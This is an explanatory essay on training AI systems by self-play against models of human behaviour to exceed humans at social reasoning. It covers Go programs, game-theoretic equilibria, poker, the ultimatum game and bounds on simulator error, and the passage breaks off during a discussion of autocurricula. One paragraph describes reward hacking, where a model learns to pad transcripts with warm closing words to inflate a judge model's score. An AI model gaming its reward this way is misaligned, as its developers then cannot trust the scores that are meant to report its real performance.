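# Self-play against learned models of human behaviour as a route to better-than-human social reasoning

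## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Self-play trains an AI system by having it interact with current or earlier copies of itself. It has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human. Some AI researchers think the same method could make AI systems better than humans at *social reasoning*, which means working out what others believe, want and will do, and choosing words and actions accordingly. The forum post *an observation on self play* recounts a 2017 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, speculated about this.

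Under the proposal, developers first train a *human model*, which learns from human data to predict what people will do or say. A system then practises against that model or against copies of itself, and keeps whatever works.

A system being trained to sell used cars can learn from transcripts of real sales how buyers react to a high opening price and how to talk like the sellers. If it only imitates those sellers, it will probably sell about as well as they did. With practice, it might find approaches that none of them tried.

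Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off in games. Imitation predicts human actions well but may fall short of expert strength, while self-play produces strong players whose moves people may find hard to understand and coordinate with. Being hard to understand doesn't hurt a chess player, but a car seller whom buyers can't understand won't sell any cars.

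### Rewards, games and judges

The practice step relies on *reinforcement learning*. Sutskever explained the basic idea in a talk transcribed by Hart (*Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, 2018), saying that the system tries something random and, if the result is better than expected, does it again. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action or utterance. The car seller's policy might be to open high and then give up half the remaining difference at each round. The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise, for instance the profit on the car.

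The reward often comes only at the end. As Sutskever explained to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the simplest method then uses that final score as the training signal for every step that led to it. A seller who insults the buyer but still makes the sale gets credit for the insult. It takes many conversations to show that insults lose sales.

Self-play gives a system an opponent of suitable strength. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner who trained against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. A system that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, whatever its skill.

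The result of practice depends on the kind of game, where "game" means any situation in which each side's result depends on what the others do. Chess is a *two-player zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most social life is closer to the car sale, which is a *general-sum game* because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and seller want different prices, but both may prefer a deal to no deal, and a seller who wants repeat business has some interest in satisfying the buyer.

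Two ideas from game theory describe what it means to play well. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each picks at random with equal odds. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given partner or opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, the best response is to throw paper every time.

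A strategy that avoids losing on average can be very different from one that wins the most against a particular opponent. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that beat the world's best players, explains the difference in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. His programs played an equilibrium strategy, which on average loses to nobody. A human expert might win more money against a weak player by noticing that the player folds too easily and then bluffing more often. But this is risky, because an opponent can set a trap for anyone who adapts.

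In two-player zero-sum games, self-play is mathematically guaranteed to converge on an equilibrium, and an equilibrium player needs no knowledge of the particular opponent. Finding a best response does require that knowledge, and so does coordination, because it rests on *conventions*, which are ways of doing things that work only if the others follow them too. In Brown's example, everybody at a table is speaking French, so continuing in English is bad play, however good the English is. In the proposal, a model of human behaviour is meant to supply this knowledge.

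The rules of chess and Go determine who won, but no rule determines who did well in a conversation between two friends who have quarrelled. Researchers therefore often give the transcript to another language model, a *judge model*, and use its score as the reward. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score each participant in a simulated conversation on seven criteria, including whether they reached a private goal, how believable they were and what happened to the relationship. Using a judge model risks *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if the judge scores warm closing words too highly, the model being trained will learn to add them to raise its score.

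### How Go programs outgrew human games

The proposal is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo, which went through both steps. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with imitation. They trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the move the human player made. The network predicted correctly 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

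Then they copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a pool so that it wouldn't learn to beat only one opponent. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end of the game. After this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started from. The researchers next used self-play games to train another network to predict the winner from any position, and combined the parts with a search that looked many moves ahead. The resulting program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

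Even after self-play had produced a stronger network, the one that imitated human players worked better for suggesting moves to the search. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans pick from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how it started from completely random play and learned by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the full account in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That result reflects several changes, including a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo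 Zero, but with human data and hand-built features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict expert moves. It predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting to train. So in Go, the program did not need to learn to predict people in order to play well. The researchers wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

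This lesson does not carry straight over to social reasoning. A winning position in Go is winning whoever the opponent is, so the program could learn from a model of human play at first and then discard it. But whether an apology is a good one depends on how the person who hears it reacts, which can't be worked out from rules alone. A system that deals with people therefore has to keep some knowledge of them, wherever that knowledge comes from.

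### The parallel with language models

In the 2025 Latent Space interview, Brown described three stages in AlphaGo's development and said that language models had so far followed a similar path. AlphaGo first learned from a large body of human games, and language models first learn from a large body of human text, which is called *pretraining*. Both are strong but not superhuman after this stage. AlphaGo then improved greatly by searching ahead before each move, as language models have by reasoning at length before each answer. The last stage was self-play, which took Go programs far beyond human ability. Brown said that language models did not yet have this stage, and he warned that the parallel is misleading because Go is a zero-sum game.

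The retelling also simplifies the order of the stages. The 2016 AlphaGo already used self-play, and its search relied on a network trained on self-play games. Self-play without human games came later, with AlphaGo Zero. For language models, that would presumably mean starting with no human text, which hardly anyone plans to do for a system that has to talk to people. The stage still to come is therefore closer to the original AlphaGo's self-play, which followed training on human games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

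Work on the proposal has begun with small models. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* treats a model's abilities as performance in a competitive game and has the model play against itself, without new data. Its experiments use a version of Meta's Llama with about three billion parameters and cover instruction following, mathematics and coding, but not social skills. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to conversation. They compared their work to AlphaGo, but noted that conversation is far more open-ended than Go.

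### Three versions of the proposal

People who talk about "self-play for social skills" may have any of three set-ups in mind.

**In version (a), copies of one system practise with each other.** In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one language model plays every participant in a conversation. Each copy receives the conversation so far and a description of its own role, then writes its next utterance. When the conversation ends, each participant gets a score, and training adjusts the model they share. The only model of human behaviour is the one implicit in the language model, which has been trained on a great deal of human text. Version (a) by itself includes nothing to keep the copies talking and reacting like people as training continues.

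**Version (b): self-play held close to a human model.** The copies still practise with each other, but they pay a penalty for straying from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, developed this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Each player tries to maximise

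$$u(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$$

$\pi$ is the player's policy, and $u(\pi)$ is its expected reward given what the others do. $\tau$ is a policy that imitates humans, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference, so the player tries only to maximize its expected reward when $\lambda$ is zero and does what a human would probably do when $\lambda$ is very large.

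**In version (c), a system trains against a fixed simulator of people.** This *user simulator* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation and stays unchanged while the system trains. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator made by prompting an ordinary language model to act as a user with one trained on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Strictly speaking, version (c) is reinforcement learning with the simulator as part of the environment, not self-play, because the simulator is not a copy of the learner. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) presents this approach as a way to improve assistants before real users meet them.

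In the formula from Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues let the system assume one value of $\lambda$ for the other players and use a lower one itself, so that it expects human-like behaviour from them but is freer to depart from human behaviour itself. Setting the two values to their extremes gives the other versions.

| $\lambda$ for the other players | $\lambda$ for the system itself | What training aims at |
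|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium among reward-seekers, as in version (a) |
| Moderate | Lower | Strong play among human-like players: version (b) |
| Very large | Zero | Best response to a fixed human model: version (c) |
| Very large | Very large | Imitation of people |

Each version depends on a different assumption. Version (a) assumes that skills that work on a copy will also work on people. Version (c) assumes that the simulator is right about people, including in situations that its data hardly cover. This is hard to achieve because sales transcripts, for example, record how buyers react to sellers who behave like ordinary sellers. To outdo those sellers, a system must at some point do something they didn't do, and the simulator is then extrapolating. Version (b) limits this problem by keeping the system near familiar behaviour, but presumably gives up some possible improvement.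 Success with one version is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### What "surpassing humans" would have to mean

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol showed that it could beat a top human player at Go. The corresponding test for social reasoning is whether a system gets better results with real people than skilled humans do at the same task. A higher score with simulated people does not meet this test. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant against a prompted simulator, and it earned higher rewards from its judges in conversations with that simulator. But when 283 real people took part in a comparison, it beat its own untrained version only 51% of the time. This is a *sim-to-real gap*, the loss in performance when a system trained in simulation is used with real people. Even a clear win would have shown only that training improved the assistant, because it was not compared with a skilled human.

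Experiments of the right form exist. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports on four in which AI systems and several kinds of human persuader, up to champion debaters, tried to change real people's minds. They covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The results depended heavily on the conditions. According to Import AI (2026), the AI's lead over coached elite debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human writing speed. Whether typing faster is part of being better at persuasion is partly a matter of definition, but anyone who says that AI has surpassed humans at persuasion should say which comparison they mean.

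"Better results" needs a definition too. In a general-sum game such as a sale, the seller's profit, the buyer's satisfaction and the total benefit to both are different quantities, and a system can raise one while lowering another. Doing at least as well as the other side is too weak a standard. Brown's poker programs met it but could still earn less from a weak player than a human expert would. Someone who has to calm an angry customer or settle a dispute should be judged by how well they do with the particular people involved.

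The proposal also claims that self-play produces the skill, which calls for a second comparison. An AI system that out-argues champion debaters has surpassed them at that task, but its skill may come from pretraining, broad knowledge or speed. To show that self-play made the difference, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it, again on real people.

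## What self-play guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

The theoretical case for self-play rests on the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem shows why a program can train only against copies of itself and still do at least as well as any human opponent. Much of this reasoning no longer applies once the players' interests partly agree.

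### The minimax theorem

Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average winnings when that player uses strategy $x$ and the opponent uses strategy $y$. Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent wins $-u(x,y)$. A strategy can be a random mixture, such as throwing rock half the time and paper half the time. For games with finitely many moves, the theorem is that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v$$

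On the left, the first player reveals a strategy, and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent reveals first. Without randomness, revealing first is a handicap, because anyone who announces "rock" will lose to paper. With random mixtures, the handicap disappears, and both orders give the same number $v$, the *value* of the game.

Suppose self-play has found an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. The opponent can't gain by changing alone, so no $y$ pushes the first player's winnings below $u(x^*,y^*)$. The first player can't gain by changing either, so no $x$ does better than that against $y^*$. It follows that $u(x^*,y^*)=v$ and that

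$$u(x^*,y) \ge v \quad \text{for every } y$$

"Every $y$" includes beginners, champions and people with odd habits that never came up in training. If the rules treat both players alike, or the players swap sides between games, $v$ is zero and $x^*$ can't lose on average to anyone, so it needs no human model. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent.

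Brown and Sandholm (2019), who introduced the poker program Pluribus, observe that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect an opponent's weaknesses.

Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. If two laboratories each find an equilibrium independently, the first laboratory's $x^*$ and the second's $y^*$ still form an equilibrium.

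### Why the strategies have to be averaged

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but whether self-play finds it depends on how the copies learn. For example, a program that always trains to beat its latest version at rock-paper-scissors will cycle through the three moves. If one version throws rock, the next learns to throw paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but later versions are as easy to beat as the first.

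The remedy is to learn from the whole history of play. In *fictitious play*, an early method, each player makes a best response to the average of everything the opponent has done. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a later method called *regret matching*. For every action, each player keeps a running total, called the *regret*, of how much better that action would have done than the player's actual strategy. The player then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to the regret. The current strategy may keep circling, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

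The reason fits in a few lines. Let $g$ be the first player's average winnings over all the rounds, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average strategies. Suppose that neither player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round by sticking to any single strategy throughout. Then

$$\min_y u(\bar x, y) \ge g - \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x u(x, \bar y) \le g + \varepsilon$$

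The second inequality implies that $v$ is at most $g+\varepsilon$, and the first implies that $\bar x$ earns at least $g-\varepsilon$ against any opponent. So $\bar x$ earns at least $v-2\varepsilon$ against any opponent, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as play continues. The number of rounds needed grows at worst in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the version of regret matching that Bakhtin and colleagues used, so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

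Training AlphaGo's network against a random pool of earlier versions served a similar purpose, though without this proof. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top humans, who learned to beat the systems after gaining more experience. They suggest this happened because the training methods didn't guarantee reaching an equilibrium. So even in a two-player zero-sum game, a system trained by self-play may still be beatable.

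### Not losing is different from winning the most

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing each move a third of the time still gains nothing on average against this opponent. Throwing paper every time wins half the throws and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per throw. But an opponent who noticed this could switch to scissors and win every throw.

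Brown's poker programs had the same limitation against weak players. Fitting a strategy to a player takes information about that player. In the interview with Latent Space, Brown said that a human expert gets a good sense of an opponent within a dozen hands, whereas the poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000, though the number has since come down. A model of how people typically play should help, because a program that already accounts for common mistakes has less to learn about each new opponent. So a human model is useful even where the minimax theorem holds, although there it only helps the program win by more.

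Brown went further in his objection to extending self-play, saying that the minimax strategy is "not a useful policy anymore" outside two-player zero-sum games. It guards against the most damaging opponent possible, so a negotiator who followed it would turn down many good deals.

Redesigning an activity as a zero-sum contest doesn't help much either. Brown's example is mathematics, with one model rewarded for posing questions that another can't answer. The questioner could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for the other model but teaches it nothing of interest. The theorem would apply to this contest, but self-play would produce the wrong skill.

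### Several equilibria, and no way to choose between them

Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, because nobody gains by switching alone. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a simpler example in which two players each choose $a$ or $b$ and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Self-play will find a perfect solution. But if one player learned $a$ in its own training and the other learned $b$, they score 0 when they meet, although each is playing its part of an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who learned different equilibria could not do worse by meeting in this way.

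An agent doesn't learn which side of the road people drive on from more self-play. The convention it settles on can depend on accidents of training. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a game designed so that some conventions are harder to find by chance than others. When the researchers trained a population of agents on it by self-play, most learned the easy conventions and only a few learned the hardest one. The conventions that random exploration finds first may not be the ones people use.

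Language models also show how arbitrary the choice can be. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of different models played a game in which both players want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. When the models answered directly, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera. The player in the first seat preferred the opera, whichever model it was, so the result did not come from one model reasoning better than the other. The order of the words may have been responsible, because "opera" also came first in the list of options.

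In general-sum games, the learning methods described above also may not reach an ordinary equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright explain that these methods converge on something looser, in which the players' choices depend on each other as if a traffic light were directing them. The copies' shared training history can take the light's place. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day and, in training, fall into a pattern in which one goes while the other waits, and each goes first half the time. Outside that pattern, each driver keeps only the habit of going half the time. When two such drivers meet, they will both go, and crash, a quarter of the time. The coordination that copies learn together therefore doesn't transfer to a player who didn't train with them.

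### Repeated games and the folk theorem

Suppose two colleagues work together every week, and each can either share credit or grab it. Each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Played once, this is the prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to grab. Repeating the game adds many more equilibria.

Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each week's payoff counts $\delta$ times as much as the previous week's. Each follows the rule "share until the other grabs, then grab forever". Always sharing is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Grabbing now brings 5 once and 1 in every later week, which is worth $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Sharing is at least as good whenever $\delta \ge 1/2$, so cooperation is an equilibrium if the colleagues are patient enough. Both grabbing every week is still an equilibrium too.

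Many arrangements in between are also equilibria. The colleagues might alternate between weeks in which both share and weeks in which only the first one grabs. The first then averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second has reason to accept this, because the threatened alternative is 1. Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*, because it was widely known among them in the 1950s before anyone published it. In its usual form, it holds that if players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

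Friendships, marriages and jobs are all repeated games, which can have many equilibria. A developer who reports that self-play has reached an equilibrium in one of them has said little about how the system will behave. It may have learned to share, to grab, or to exploit a partner as much as the partner will tolerate. Human societies have norms about which of these arrangements are acceptable, and a system has to learn those norms from people because the payoffs alone don't determine them.

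### More than two players

With more than two players, equilibrium strategies chosen independently may not form an equilibrium together, even when the total winnings are fixed. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game as an example. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes one independently and picks a position from it, the players will almost certainly not be evenly spaced.

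Finding an equilibrium is also harder. When Brown and Sandholm wrote, nobody knew of an efficient algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a dummy player who absorbs the others' gains and losses turns any two-player game into one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a similar gap in games designed to align language models with human preferences. The two-player version is constant-sum (the payoffs add up to the same total), and self-play can learn an equilibrium efficiently. For more players there was no general guarantee, and the paper gives only partial ones.

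Self-play has nevertheless worked in a six-player game. Pluribus learned no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, with no human data. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost roughly $144 in cloud computing. During play, it improved on this strategy by searching ahead. The search allowed for each player continuing with the basic strategy or with a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. This is a crude hedge against not knowing the opponents, and it uses no model of how humans play.

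No theorem guaranteed that Pluribus would win at six-player poker, but it came out ahead when Brown and Sandholm tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. With one copy of Pluribus and five humans at the table, Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes.) With five copies and one human, it won 32 per 1,000, with a standard error of 15. Both margins are uncertain because the standard errors are large.

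MacQueen and Wright's explanation starts from *polymatrix games*, in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games against each of the others. Cai and colleagues had shown that self-play with regret-minimising methods reaches an equilibrium in these games if the payoffs of all players add up to a constant. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't by itself protect a player, as a three-player example shows. Players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Everyone gets 0, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, each gains 1 and player 0 loses 2.

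To rule this out, the pairwise games must be close to equilibrium as well. Let $\gamma$ be the most that anyone could gain by changing strategy in a single pairwise game, and let $\delta$ now stand for how far the real game's payoffs are from those of the nearest constant-sum polymatrix game. For $n$ players, MacQueen and Wright prove that new opponents can reduce a self-taught player's payoff, compared with what it earned in training, by at most

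$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

In the example with three players, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is 2, exactly what player 0 loses.

Texas hold'em is too large to check, so they tested three-player Leduc poker, a miniature game with eight cards. Among the strategies self-play produced, $\gamma \approx 0.004$ and $\delta \approx 0.009$, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The measured losses when strategies from different training runs met were on average about two and a half times smaller than the bounds. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends heavily on conventions, both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ were much larger.

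They conjecture that good poker players, both human professionals and self-taught programs like Pluribus, all play in a region of the game where it nearly splits into two-player contests. If so, Pluribus succeeded partly because skilled humans happen to play that way in poker, where the rules forbid players to team up. Interactions seem much less likely to split into pairs in an office or a family, where what one person can do to another depends on who else will help. In seven-player Diplomacy, where players do team up, Bakhtin and colleagues found signs that self-play reaches equilibria incompatible with the way humans play.

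### The ultimatum game

One of the simplest bargaining games shows what goes wrong when the other player is a person. The *proposer* offers the *responder* a share of 10 units of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing. The game has many equilibria, since any offer is part of one if it is exactly the least the responder will accept. But a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this should offer 1.

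Self-play between selfish learners tends towards that result. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained a proposer and a responder together on a $10 version of the game, rewarding each with the money it received. The proposer learned to make unfair offers, and the responder learned to accept every one. Changing the set-up can weaken this tendency. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes learners that take turns in the two roles and draw on past rounds. Fair splits can survive in this repeated game because a responder can do better over time by refusing low offers until the proposer raises them.

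Real people don't behave like the selfish learners even when they play only once. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, report from several such meta-analyses that the most common offer is an even split, fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less, and the rejection rate falls roughly linearly as the offer rises. The usual explanation is that responders would rather give up some money than be treated unfairly.

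The table below shows what each offer is worth to the proposer under two sets of acceptance rates. The first set is invented to keep the example simple. The second comes from *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, a small study that also varied how much each player had contributed to the pot.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance (invented) | Average profit | Acceptance (measured) | Average profit |
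|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.38 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.60 | 4.20 | 0.58 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 0.81 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.99 | 4.94 |

With the invented rates, a proposer that learned from selfish self-play offers 1. It expects to keep 9 because its training partner always accepted, but it earns only 0.9 on average. The best offer to these people is 4, which earns 5.1 on average. With the measured rates, the best offer is an even split, by a small margin. So generous offers needn't reflect generosity, since a purely selfish proposer who understood people would make them too.

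A human model fixes the problem only if its errors don't change which action training selects. Training favours actions with high predicted profit, including those whose profit the model overestimates. Suppose the model has the invented rates correct except that it puts the chance of accepting an offer of 1 at 0.60 instead of 0.10. The predicted profit from offering 1 is then $9 \times 0.60 = 5.4$, which beats the 5.1 from offering 4. Training therefore selects the offer of 1, which earns an average of only 0.9 with real people. Underestimating the chance of acceptance would have done no harm, because the system would have avoided an offer that was bad anyway.

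Something like this may have happened in work by Coletta and colleagues. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as "a human called Jerry", trained a responder on its answers and then trained a proposer against that responder. The responder refused only offers below $2, so the proposer learned to offer exactly $2 and keep $8. They counted this as successfully reproducing human behaviour, since humans also reject low offers. But at the table's 38% acceptance rate, an offer of 2 earns the proposer about 3.1 on average, well short of the 4.9 from an even split. In *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, a small brain-imaging study, people accepted only 24% of such offers, which would lower the average to 1.9.

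The right model also depends on who is playing and how much money is at stake. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite average offers ranging from 26% in an experiment in Peru to 51% in one in Japan. They found that responders' behaviour differed between regions but found no such difference for proposers, and that responders rejected less when more money was at stake. A simulator that fits students playing for $10 could be badly wrong about other people, or about the same students playing for a month's rent.

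### How much an imperfect simulator can cost

The damage can be bounded. Suppose the person replies $T$ times in a conversation, which ends with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that at every point in every possible conversation, the simulator's distribution of replies differs from real people's by at most $e$ in *total variation*. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of replies. If people accept an offer 10% of the time and the simulator accepts it 60% of the time, the total variation is 0.5.

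Now run a conversation with a person and one with the simulator side by side, using the same policy and the same random choices on the system's side. When two distributions differ by at most $e$, it is possible to draw from both at once in such a way that the draws match with probability at least $1-e$. So at each turn, as long as the two conversations have been identical up to then, the chance that they part ways is at most $e$. Over $T$ turns, the chance that they ever part is at most $Te$. If they never part, the rewards are equal, and if they do, the rewards differ by at most 1. Writing $V(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ with people and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its average reward in simulation, this gives

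$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le Te$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that does best in simulation and $\pi^*$ the one that does best with people. Moving from people to simulation and back costs at most $Te$ each way:

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - Te \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*) - Te \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2Te$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ in simulation. So the policy chosen in simulation is at most $2Te$ worse than the best possible policy.

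With ten replies and an error of 1% per reply, the simulator misjudges a policy by at most 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.2. With an error of 5% per reply, the limit on the loss is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound is uninformative. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in a conversation with 20 replies, $e$ must be no more than 0.25%. That accuracy is hard to reach, particularly because total variation counts every difference in wording. Two simulators that agree to the same price in different words can be far apart by this measure even if the wording never affects the outcome.

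The bound describes the worst case, so a simulator with a large $e$ may still produce a good policy if its errors cancel out or don't affect the reward. The ultimatum example is close to the worst case. With payoffs divided by 10 to fit the range from 0 to 1, $T=1$ and $e=0.5$, the bound on the simulator's error for any policy is 0.5. For the offer of 1, the error is 0.45, because the simulator predicts an average payoff of 0.54 and the average payoff with people is 0.09.

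The hardest condition to meet is that $e$ must hold in the conversations the trained policy brings about. Developers usually test a simulator on conversations people have already had. Suppose that 4% of human proposers offer 1, about the most that Schank and Miller's summary allows, and that the simulator is wrong by 0.5 about those offers and perfect about all others. Its average error on human data is $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, which looks excellent. But the trained policy always offers 1, so the simulator's average error on the policy's offers is 0.5.

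This also explains what keeping a policy close to human behaviour achieves. If a policy is at most $C$ times as likely as people to bring about any given situation, the average error it meets is at most $C$ times the average error on human data. The policy that always offers 1 does so 25 times as often as people, so the bound on its average error is $25 \times 0.02 = 0.5$. A policy limited to $C=2$ would meet an average error of at most 0.04, but it could offer 1 at most 8% of the time. The penalty in version (b) of the proposal is a softer limit of this kind, because it restrains the average logarithm of the ratio and not its maximum.

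The other remedy is to let the trained policy deal with real people and add the results to the simulator's data. If the policy made a hundred real offers of 1, people would accept about ten of them, while the model predicted sixty, which is more than enough to expose the mistake. In a long negotiation, the retrained policy may then move to another situation that the data hardly cover, and the developers would have to collect data from real people again.

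## Arguments about data, practice and the limits of skill

Collecting more data from people after every round of training is slow and expensive. Self-play appeals to researchers partly because it could replace much of that data with computing power.

### Computing power in place of data

One argument for self-play is that it can keep improving an AI system after the human data run out. It assumes that AI systems improve as they learn from more data, that the supply of human data is finite, and that a system playing against itself can produce new experience for as long as its developers pay for the computing. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he found self-play interesting for this reason, because it offered "a way to create models using compute only, without data".

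He also said that the older form of self-play, in which agents compete against each other, is too narrow. In his view it is good for little besides negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. That hardly matters to someone who wants a better negotiator, but his list leans towards the competitive side of social life and doesn't obviously include comforting a friend.

Skill at one social task may not transfer to another. Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100 hours. By the same reasoning, a system could negotiate a million simulated car sales and learn little about calming an angry customer.

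The premise about finite data is also open to dispute. A commenter on the forum post *Self-Play By Analogy* pointed out that models can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss compared with new text, and up to about 16 times with some benefit. Repetition eases the general shortage of text, but it doesn't add the records most needed for social skill, which show what happened when someone tried an unusual approach on a real person.

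More experience isn't necessarily new experience, either. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that a reinforcement learner in a small, unchanging world settles into repeating the same actions in the same situations, and then stops learning however long it runs. To keep learning, it needs a world that keeps changing, and they propose that other learners can provide that change.

### Rivals that improve together

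*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The player solves this by putting stones all along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

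They argue that a learner becomes only as skilled as its tasks require, and that a rival who is also learning keeps changing the task. The two learners produce a series of lessons that nobody had to design, which Leibo and colleagues call an *autocurriculum*. In the car sale, the seller learns to open high and the buyer learns to threaten to leave. The seller then learns to tell bluffs from real threats, so the buyer has to learn to bluff better.

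Cooperation can also produce such a series. When villagers share a fishery, each gains by taking too many fish, so the village needs to punish overfishing. But punishing people takes time and makes enemies, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. The village then needs a way to make people do their share. In one simulation that Leibo and colleagues cite, some agents learned to punish those who took too much.

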